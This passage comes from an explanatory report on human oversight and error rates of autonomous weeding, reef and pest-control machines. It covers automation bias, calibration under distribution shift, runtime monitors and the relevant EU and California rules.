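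COTSbot works much more slowly. QUT expected it to give more than 200 injections in up to eight hours, and 200 would leave 144 seconds for each. A person who needs ten seconds per starfish would spend only 33 minutes on approvals. The robot's creator, Matthew Dunbabin, also imagined fleets of 10 or 100 robots. One person could barely keep up with 10 robots, which would leave 14 seconds per starfish, and could not keep up with 100, which would leave 1.4 seconds. The robots would also need a working connection to that person, which is difficult to provide underwater without a tether.

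The average time between actions can be a misleading guide to whether a person has time to approve each one. A Felixer cat trap fires about once every 15 nights on average, so a ranger with 100 traps would have only six or seven firings a night to approve, but each animal passes the trap in moments. A cage trap gives the ranger time by holding the animal, though someone then has to visit every cage.

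| Arrangement | Laser weeder | COTSbot | Felixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Too fast | Feasible with a live connection | The animal leaves first |
| Review of referred cases | A small share, mostly for a later pass | Feasible from photographs | Same effect as holding fire |
| Supervision with a stop button | Ends a run of errors | Feasible with a live connection | Nobody is present |
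| Limits set beforehand | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |

### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Even with enough time, a reviewer may simply agree with the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice when other information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students on a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

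Experts make similar errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
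|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. Some of the ratings were probably close calls, and an expert is easier to sway on those than on whether an object is a starfish. The results are still a serious problem for anyone who expects a reviewer to correct the machine, because the radiologists' errors followed the machine's.

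Adding a person can make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most likely to help with cases that people judge better than the classifier does, such as an animal missing from its training data.

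### Missing errors because they are rare

As a machine improves, its reviewer sees fewer mistakes, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. They had learned to give up early, and when tools were rarest, they typically ended a search in less time than it took on average to find one.

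*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of rare targets.

If a reviewer overlooked a machine's wrong proposals at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, the results for every 10,000 proposals would be as follows.

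| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals | Share the reviewer misses | Wrong firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Reducing the machine's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would cut wrong proposals tenfold but wrong firings only about fivefold, because the reviewer would miss a larger share of the wrong proposals. The machine and reviewer together would still be safer than before, but an engineer who assumed that the reviewer always misses 16 percent of wrong proposals would expect 16 wrong firings when there would be 30.

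Approving COTSbot's injections is probably easier than screening baggage, because the approver judges one object that the robot has already found, whereas a screener has to search the whole picture. But some of the suspected causes of missed rare targets apply to both tasks. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted while they looked for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. A person who has approved 150 genuine starfish in a row could easily stop paying attention in the same way.

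### The Patriot shootdowns

American Patriot batteries, which fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Patriot identified targets by programmed rules, so the case is evidence about human supervision, not machine learning.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment,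 which limited the crew's access to information from other units. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

A Patriot then shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed the pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018) by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the system had mistaken the plane for a ballistic missile. The crew had kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, only as preparation, and gave no order to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

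In its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board described the system's operation as largely automatic and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The true rate may have been different, but when real attacks are rare, a large share of even an accurate system's alarms can be false.

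A person can recognise a starfish in a photograph within a minute, but the Patriot crew could see only a symbol on a display, generated from the same radar data that the software had misclassified. More time would have helped only if they could have used it to get independent information, such as by contacting another unit. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, also blames training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that a supervised weapon becomes automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained.

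### How to make reviewers more reliable

Supporters of human review reply that designers can correct for these weaknesses. One method is to mix in test cases with known answers. If 1 percent of a machine's proposals are wrong, adding 100 wrong test proposals to every 1,000 real ones raises the share of wrong proposals to 10 percent, with only 10 percent more work. The test cases also show what share of errors each reviewer catches, but if they are easier than the machine's real mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high.

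The evidence for seeding, or inserting test cases, is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. On a reef, a false alarm means sparing a starfish that divers can kill later, so better detection may be worth the extra false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at detecting targets than having two people screen each image.

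Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But a target's frequency influenced them more than its reward did, so a bonus for each mistake found is unlikely to cancel the effect of rarity.

A blind second reading deals with automation bias more directly. The reviewer records a verdict before seeing the machine's, and a disagreement stops the action or goes to another person. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, although participants liked those designs least. A second blind reviewer would catch some of the errors the first missed, though probably not those caused by the most misleading pictures, and would double the labour.

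Designers can also train the machine to recognise which cases the person is likely to judge better. This is called learning to defer. Chow's rule, by contrast, treats the person as equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, instead train the model on its own errors and the person's together. If r is 1 for a referred case and 0 for any other, training minimises the average of

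(1 − r) × machine's loss + r × (person's loss + cost of referral).

Suppose the machine has an 80 percent chance of identifying a blurry seedling correctly and the grower has a 70 percent chance. For an unusual lettuce, the machine's chance is 90 percent and the grower's is 99 percent. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would refer the seedling to the grower first. If errors on the two plants are equally harmful and referrals take little effort, a model trained to defer would classify the seedling itself and refer the lettuce.

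*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) tested a related method on past breast-screening results. Its system, CoDoC, takes an existing classifier's score and decides whether to use it or rely on the doctors. Compared with the usual British practice of two readers and an arbitrator, it reduced false positives by 25 percent without increasing misses, and cut the doctors' workload by 66 percent. The doctors had read the images during their normal work, so the test couldn't show whether they would perform differently if they saw only the deferred cases.

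Human reviewers might perform better when the classifier defers only some cases to them, because errors are less rare among the cases they see. If a classifier makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and refers 50 cases that include six of those errors, the error rate is 12 percent among the reviewer's cases, compared with 1 percent overall. But the reviewer never sees the other four errors. Training a classifier to defer also requires examples of the reviewer's own verdicts, which become a poor guide if a tired or newly hired reviewer takes over.

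### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These duties apply as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate". Reversing an output doesn't help once a laser has fired, so the powers to override and stop matter most for irreversible actions.

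The article mostly lets the maker choose between approval, referral and supervision. But for remote biometric identification, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The experiments on automation bias suggest that measuring this would be more useful than warning overseers to stay alert.

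None of this applies yet. The amended act on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the safeguards that the Commission is due to add to the Machinery Regulation must reflect the act's relevant requirements. Those safeguards will therefore probably cover human oversight too.

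The regulation also has specific rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines, which take effect in January 2027. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2026), a remote supervisor must, where relevant, be able to stop or start such a machine or move it to a safe position, but not control it in any other way. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, so the maker cannot rely on an alert supervisor to keep bystanders safe.

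California requires a person to be much closer to the machine. Its workplace safety code requires an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever self-propelled farm equipment moves under its own power. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes an exception that lets operators work outside the normal driving position if they stay within ten feet of the controls, can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, and are close enough to stop it. The machine may not exceed two miles an hour. At that speed it takes about 3.4 seconds to travel ten feet, which gives an attentive operator time to react.

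The rule dates from the 1970s, when it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, still applies it to self-driving tractors, according to a decision by the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that a later agency memo allows driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone. Because the rule covers only the vehicle's movement, a driver in the cab of a targeted sprayer satisfies it, even though the nozzles open too quickly for the driver to approve any of the sprays.

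The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has rejected two petitions to change the rule, one in 2019 and another that Monarch Tractor filed in 2021. In the second case, it told its staff to follow a trial in which two employers could run Monarch's driver-optional tractor under special conditions. Permission for the trial was granted in August 2021 and lasted up to five years unless Cal/OSHA extended it, according to a board staff evaluation. By the end of August 2026, the board had not formally proposed a new rule.

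Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that labour unions wanted safety data from California farms, which growers can't collect under the existing law. Vineyards near Hopland may provide some experience. Six robots there treat mildew with ultraviolet light at night, although a person in the field still controls them. Running a machine in empty fields can show whether it stays on course and stops when it should, but provides little evidence of how safe it is around workers.

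## Whether confidence scores hold in conditions the model has not seen

Weighing the errors against each other and letting the machine abstain both require the confidence score to stay calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 plants scoring 0.95 are weeds. An interlock works whether or not the score is calibrated, so this is the first point on which the views differ.

Take the laser in the lettuce field, where killing a lettuce costs 50 cents and killing a weed saves five. If 95 percent of the shots scored 0.95 hit weeds, each shot gains

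0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 cents

on average. If only 80 percent of them hit weeds, the result is

0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 50 = −6 cents.

A thousand such shots then lose $60 instead of gaining $22.50. The firing threshold of 0.91 doesn't prevent this, because the machine compares the threshold with the score and has no access to the true frequency.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a classifier's training or test data and those it now works in. A new crop variety, season, soil or camera can cause it. If weeds become rarer but look the same, Elkan's correction restores the probabilities exactly. If the plants look different, no general formula can predict how the scores will change, so someone has to check them against new examples.

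### Detection in a new field

In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weed detector trained on one set of pictures works on another. They used seven public datasets containing about 17,500 images, ranging from smartphone pictures of cotton weeds to a robot's pictures of maize and beans. They trained a detector called YOLO26s, which draws a box around each weed, on each dataset in turn and tested it on all seven. This gave seven results on the same dataset the detector was trained on and 42 on a different one.

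Zdraveska and colleagues used mean average precision, or mAP. The tester sorts the detector's boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest and, at each real weed, notes what share of the boxes so far were right. Average precision is the average of these shares, with a zero for each weed the detector never finds. If a picture contains two weeds and the detector lists a weed, a lettuce and the other weed, in that order, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. The "mean" is taken over classes, though here the only class was weed. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough, and they averaged the results over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 percent.

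The weed detectors' mean average precision (mAP) fell from an average of 0.603 on their own datasets to 0.148 on others. Boxes drawn around crops counted as errors, so the drop includes mistakes that would kill crops as well as missed weeds. Detectors did best on new datasets that shared weed species with their training data. One trained on five species, including Palmer amaranth, scored 0.562 on a dataset of Palmer amaranth alone. Part of the drop may come from differences in how annotators draw boxes, which greatly lower the score when boxes must overlap closely to count as matches.

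Training one detector on all seven datasets helped on some of them. The combined detector scored 0.828 on the garden weeds, compared with 0.815 for the detector trained on them alone. But it scored only 0.324 on the robot's maize and bean pictures, although its training had included pictures from that dataset.

Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, studied a smaller change. They flew a drone over weedy cotton fields in the same part of Mississippi and at the same height (25 feet) as an earlier soybean survey. They tested detectors trained on each crop on the other and measured mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, using a single overlap threshold of 50 percent.

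| Detector | Cotton to soybean | Soybean to cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new crop from the start | 76.8 | 37.4 |
| Moved without changes | 57.8 | 7.5 |
| Moved, then trained on 5 labelled images | 66.7 | 8.8 |
| Moved, then trained on 25 labelled images | 80.0 | 9.4 |
| Moved, then trained on all the labelled images | 84.9 | 35.1 |

With 25 labelled images, the detectors recovered all the performance lost in the move to soybean but almost none of that lost in the move to cotton. Weeds are harder to detect in the cotton images anyway, as the 37.4 shows, but a farmer with a new field wouldn't know beforehand whether 25 images would be enough. Prabhakar and colleagues also used labelled validation images from the new crop to choose the best version of each detector, so someone with only 25 labelled images might do somewhat worse.

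They also tried two methods that adapt a detector to unlabelled pictures of the new crop. Both lowered the score when moving from cotton to soybean, to 50.3 and 42.8, but one of them helped a great deal on some other pairs of datasets. The researchers kept the default settings, and more tuning might have improved the results.

Both studies measure detection, not calibration. mAP depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are too high. A detector could find fewer weeds in a new field but give suitably lower scores, in which case the laser would leave more weeds standing without killing more lettuces per shot. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, recalibration improved a street-scene detector's scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

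### Calibration in a new field

Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *WeedsGalore*. They photographed a maize field near Potsdam with a drone in 2023 and trained a model on the images to label each pixel as maize, weed or background. A year later, they used the same drone to photograph another field in the same district, where the plants were at a later growth stage, and tested the model on those images.

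Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct predictions in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The error was about 0.005 on unseen parts of the first field and 0.129 on the second. Models trained on other research teams' crop pictures had errors of 0.41 to 0.52 on the second field.

If the gap of 0.129 applied to every score and always meant overconfidence, a score of 0.95 would mean an 82 percent chance of being correct, and each laser shot would lose almost five cents on average. The real gap at 0.95 could be larger or smaller, because the measure averages over all scores and all pixels, many of which are bare soil.

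Celikkan and colleagues reduced the error to 0.089 by classifying each picture five times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and averaging the results. The five results also differed widely where weeds covered the ground and the model missed many maize plants. A sprayer could be set not to spray where the results differ this much.

A change of season alone can make a model's confidence scores unreliable. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a model that maps crops from satellite images. In eight comparisons, they kept the location fixed and changed only the image dates. When the dates didn't match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Calibration error rose in seven of the eight cases, and the model confidently mislabelled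 between 12 and 51 percent of each affected scene. Running the model repeatedly with parts of the network switched off detected the change in all eight cases.

Engineers can try to repair the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number chosen to fit labelled pictures. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SatoyamaCT* on pictures from wildlife cameras in three regions of Japan. They trained a classifier on two regions and tested it on the third, leaving out each region in turn.

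| Region left out | Accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy on the most confident half | Calibration error before scaling | Calibration error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9% | 98.7% | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 98.6% | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Wakayama | 59.3% | 81.5% | 0.088 | 0.147 |

Scaling the scores more than halved the error in the two easier regions but made it much worse in Wakayama, where the scores were already least reliable. The classifier there labelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. A deer trap would have fired at those animals under almost any threshold.

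Abstention still helped in Wakayama, because pictures with higher confidence scores were somewhat more likely to be classified correctly. But nearly one in five of the most confident half was wrong, compared with little more than one in a hundred in the other regions. If a designer had chosen 50 percent coverage from the Mie results, the machine would have made about 14 times as many errors in Wakayama as the designer expected.

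Scores can also be too low. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) describes a camera-trap model for African forests that was right more often than its scores implied, with a calibration error of 0.17. A trap that relied on such scores would too often fail to fire at cats. A designer therefore can't just subtract a safety margin from every score in a new place. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, adds that calibration error can differ by class, object size and region, and that recalibrating without labels from the new conditions is difficult.

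Some researchers do report progress without such labels. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a training method that filters fine detail out of images so that the model relies more on broad patterns. The method cut calibration error by 40 percent on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. A similar cut would lower the error in the second maize field from 0.129 to 0.077, still about 15 times the error in the first.

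### Why the conformal guarantee lapses

A conformal threshold doesn't need calibrated scores, but its guarantee no longer holds when the new plants differ from the calibration sample. If a red variety looks more weed-like to the classifier than the sampled lettuces did, its plants will receive many of the highest weed scores. A threshold meant to expose 1 percent of lettuces might then expose 10 percent, and the calculation would not show the increase.

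Melki and colleagues tested their conformal sprayer on pictures from ten farms not used in training or calibration. The target was to spray at least 90 percent of weeds. The sprayer averaged 90 percent across the ten farms, but it reached only 85 percent on one farm and 78 percent on another, where it missed more than twice as many weeds as the target allowed. They attribute these shortfalls to visual differences from the calibration pictures. The average is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on other farms.

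The results also differed between weeds and crops. On the original farms, 63 percent of the images marked for spraying contained weeds. On the new farms, the average fell to 53 percent. On one of them, the rule marked 69 percent of the images for spraying, although only 24 percent contained weeds. Spraying a tolerant crop unnecessarily wastes herbicide, but a laser that met its guarantee for weeds by firing this often would destroy much of the crop.

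A grower can restore the guarantee by drawing a new calibration sample from the new field. A 1 percent limit requires at least 99 labelled lettuces, which takes about five minutes at three seconds a picture. The new threshold may be so high that many weeds survive, but the grower would learn that before losing any lettuces.

### What Carbon Robotics has published

Carbon Robotics tries to make new conditions rare. In February 2026 it launched its Large Plant Model, which, according to Loria, was trained on 150 million labelled images from more than 175 laser weeders in 15 countries. That is over 8,000 times as many images as Zdraveska and colleagues had, so their disappointing results with pooled data are weak evidence about a model trained on this much data.

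Paul Mikesell, the chief executive, told Precision Farming Dealer that most plant-recognition systems raise a warning when their certainty falls below 80 to 90 percent, and that people then label the pictures for retraining. He said the Large Plant Model instead breaks an unknown plant down into thousands of features and compares them with those of plants it has already seen. According to Mikesell, the model needs only one picture of a new species to recognise it from then on.

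The company also reduces shift by controlling the lighting. Mikesell told Wessling that its cameras work with lamps that flash five times as bright as the sun, which removes shadows and keeps pictures similar at different times of day. This removes one common cause of shift, but a new lettuce variety can still look different from an old one.

None of these accounts reports how often the model mistakes crop plants for weeds when the crop is new to it, or what share of shots at a given confidence score hit weeds. The Rutgers and Cornell trials found crop injury of up to 3 percent, but they took place in 2024, before the launch, and didn't report injury by score.

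A calibration figure from the company's usual test pictures wouldn't show whether confidence scores hold in new conditions. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-health classifier, reports a calibration error of only 1.6 percent on its own test set and warns that this figure doesn't describe confidence on pictures that differ from that set. Even within the test set, the classifier gave 82 wrong answers with confidence above 0.95, 18 of them above 0.99.

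A better test would leave one crop out of the training data, run the machine over that crop with the lasers off, and count how many of the intended shots in each score band were aimed at crop plants. Carbon Robotics has the machines and pictures for this test. It would also have to repeat part of the test after a grower adds photographs, because earlier error rates may no longer apply. Adding 25 labelled images failed to repair the cotton detector, which is a reason to check whether a grower's two or three photographs are enough, though that detector began with far less training.

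### The Felixer in Tasmania

A hand-written rule has no confidence score, but it can also fail in a new place. Rickards, Read and colleagues (*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, 2022) tested the cat trap in Tasmania, where several native predators are about the size of a cat. The units used the older, hand-written rule and ran in photo-only mode, which records what the trap would have done but squirts no poison. The trial covered nine field sites and two wildlife parks in Tasmania and one reserve in New South Wales, and recorded 4,376 passes by animals that people could identify from the photographs.

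| Animal | Passes | Share the trap would have squirted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.7% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% (one pass) |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The researchers had expected quolls to be at high risk because they resemble cats in size and shape. The photographs suggest why the rule did not target them. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably breaks the lower blocking beam. Quolls also tended to run past the trap, whereas cats walked. Devils were closer to cats in shape, size and gait. The researchers had misjudged which animal the machine was likely to mistake for a cat, and the trial revealed this without poisoning any animals.

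The trap also recognised only about half the cats that passed, compared with 77 and 82 percent in earlier mainland trials. A stricter rule would spare more devils but miss more cats, and a looser rule would do the opposite. One co-author runs the company that makes the Felixer, though the results are unfavourable to the product.

Moving a machine can change how much harm an error does, as well as how often errors occur. Red kangaroos tolerate the poison well, but eastern grey kangaroos are far more sensitive. According to figures that Rickards and colleagues cite, a full cartridge is a dose that would kill about half of eastern greys weighing 27 kilograms. A threshold based on the harm of squirting a red kangaroo would be much too low among eastern greys, even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

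Tasmanian devils tolerate the poison better than eastern grey kangaroos do. One cartridge holds less than the dose that would kill half of the smallest devils likely to meet a trap, which weigh about 2.5 kilograms. Many would survive a single squirt, but Rickards and colleagues warn that a sick devil may be unable to feed or defend itself. They recommend repeating the tests on devils for any version of the trap that uses a learned classifier. The Wakayama results support that advice, because a camera trained to recognise cats in one region may label an unfamiliar animal as a cat with high confidence.

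### Limits on operating conditions

Confidence scores can fail without any outward sign, so engineers add monitors that look for the shift in conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into monitors that check the operating conditions, those that look for unfamiliar inputs, and those that look for signs that the model is failing.

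The designer limits the machine's working conditions by listing those that the tests covered, such as the crop, its growth stage, the camera's height and the machine's speed. Sensors measure what they can and the operator enters the rest. If any condition is outside the list, the machine either does not act or switches to a fallback mode, as See & Spray Select does when its boom rises too high.

Checking conditions against set limits is the only method here that can stop the machine before it takes a picture. Checking the calendar against the local growing season could have caught the satellite model's failures, which its confidence did not reveal. But the check covers only conditions somebody thought to list. If the list allows "lettuce", red lettuce passes even if the model has never seen it. Dario and colleagues point out that people often use learned models precisely because they can't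 fully specify the conditions, and that a model can also fail in conditions well within its limits.

### Statistical tests on incoming images

A test can compare new pictures with old ones without anyone naming the difference:

1. Store a reference set of training pictures as the lists of numbers that the classifier computes from them.
2. Collect a batch of new pictures and compute the same numbers.
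3. Measure how far the two sets differ.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried several shift-detection tests on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and applied them to two others. In one case, accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. The tests examined batches of 16, 32 or 64 pictures and generally detected the shift more often in larger batches, although one worked consistently well with only 16. Every picture in these batches came from the new collection, which makes the shift easier to detect than if only a few did. The detection rates don't measure how often the tests would raise false alarms.

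The delay before the test can run depends on how quickly pictures arrive. If a laser weeder photographs each plant it shoots and fires 10,000 times a minute, it fills a batch of 64 in 0.4 seconds. If one shot in five wrongly hits a lettuce, it kills about 13 lettuces in that time. A cat trap that four animals pass each night needs 16 nights to fill the same batch. If half of those animals are Tasmanian devils, the trap will have squirted about seven of them by then.

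Small changes take longer to detect. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a limit on the delay for one kind of continuous test. If the change comes soon after monitoring begins, the limit grows roughly with the inverse square of the change's size, so a change half as large may take four times as long to detect. The limit also rises with the time the machine has spent in normal conditions. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) presents a detector whose delay depends less on that time. In simulations, the delay grew by only two to four observations each time the normal period became about 2.7 times longer.

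These tests measure how much the data differ, not how much harm the difference causes. Darker soil after rain may raise an alarm even though the classifier still classifies plants accurately. A few red lettuces among hundreds of green ones may change the batch too little to raise an alarm, even though the laser kills every red one.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also judge each picture separately. It calculates how far the picture is from the training pictures, or how evenly the classifier's score is spread over the classes, and blocks the shot if the result passes a limit. The six methods that Almansour and Tonguz tested took 0.1 to 4 milliseconds per picture. A 16-laser weeder has only nine milliseconds for each weed, but that would be enough for such a check, so it could block even the first wrong shot.

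The checks were not very accurate, however. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, they rated the unfamiliar one as less familiar 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the threshold was set to classify 95 percent of one group correctly, they misclassified 83 to 88 percent of the other. A laser using that threshold would either reject most familiar plants or shoot most unfamiliar ones.

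Confidence scores can also become less reliable in the same places where the classifier makes more errors. Inoshita and colleagues tested whether a classifier's low confidence could identify species absent from its training data. By the same measure, it did so 96 percent of the time in Mie but only 66 percent in Wakayama, where the classifier also made the most errors on species it had been trained on.

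An unfamiliar picture is also only a rough sign of an error, since a model may classify some unfamiliar pictures correctly and some ordinary ones incorrectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that discards a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, even when the picture looks valid and the output is confident. This could catch some errors that the other monitors miss, but it would not catch a lettuce that activates exactly the features of a weed.

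### Labelled spot checks

Only a person labeling some of the plants can directly check whether a score of 0.95 still means a 95 percent chance that the plant is a weed. The grower takes a random sample of recent shots with scores near 0.95, looks at the pictures from before the laser fired, and counts the lettuces. In a sample of 50, a calibrated machine should have hit two or three. If the grower stops the machine at six or more, a calibrated machine would cause a false alarm in about 4 percent of checks, and the check would catch a machine that hits lettuces a fifth of the time in about 95 percent of cases.

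*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a continuous version of this idea. The method tracks an estimate of the model's average loss and raises an alarm only when the loss rises too far above its normal level, while limiting false alarms. Darker soil would trigger an alarm only if the model's errors also increased.

A spot check of a laser weeder's shots cannot reveal the weeds it missed, so the grower also needs to inspect plants it left alone. Checking by hand is also slow. Labelling 50 pictures at three seconds each takes two and a half minutes, and at its top rate the machine fires 25,000 times in that period. If a fifth of those shots hit lettuces, the grower loses 5,000 plants, worth 2,500 dollars, before the labelling is finished.

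The grower can avoid that loss by testing the machine in photo-only mode before turning on the lasers. The machine drives over several parts of the new field, and the grower labels photos of 50 plants it would have shot. This takes a few minutes per field and kills no plants, but it can't detect changes later in the day. Fifty photos are enough to distinguish 95 percent accuracy from 80 percent, but far too few to show that the machine avoids shooting 999 of every 1,000 lettuces.

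## How much field evidence shows that wrong firings are rare enough

A machine that poisons animals must very rarely make mistakes, and it takes a long time to measure how often rare mistakes happen. Pedler and colleagues counted the Felixer cat trap's errors in Sturt National Park, in the desert of north-western New South Wales, from March 2021 to August 2023. They placed up to nine traps beside fences and tracks and examined photographs from 17,425 occasions when something passed one.

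The traps, which target cats and foxes, fired 304 times. They fired on 292 of 1,144 passes by cats, at one fox, and at 11 non-targets: eight red kangaroos, a euro (another kind of kangaroo), a bilby and a tumbleweed. Pedler and colleagues report a specificity of 99.93 percent, meaning that the traps did not fire on 99.93 percent of passes by anything other than a cat or fox. Two of the authors hold shares in the company that makes the trap, and one of them runs it. Both helped to design the study and prepare the paper but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

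### One trial, several error rates

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong firings per non-target pass | 11 of 16,277 | 0.07% |
| Wrong firings as a share of all shots | 11 of 304 | 3.6% |
| Red kangaroo passes that drew fire | 8 of 1,191 | 0.67% |
| Bilby passes that drew fire | 1 of 164 | 0.61% |
| Euro passes that drew fire | 1 of 39 | 2.6% |

The 99.93 percent figure depends heavily on which animals and objects happened to pass the trap. About seven in ten of the non-target passes were by small rodents (5,519), vehicles (2,389), or debris and moving plants (3,527). A mouse is too short to reach the beams that trigger the trap, so more passes by mice would raise the specificity without reducing the risk to bilbies. Leaving out these three groups triples the error rate, to 10 in 4,842, or 0.21 percent.

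About one shot in 28 was wrong, so a ranger who finds an empty cartridge can infer that the trap probably fired at a cat. The error rate over time is more useful for planning. The traps fired wrongly once every 422 trap-nights (one trap set for one night), so ten traps running all year would make about nine wrong firings.

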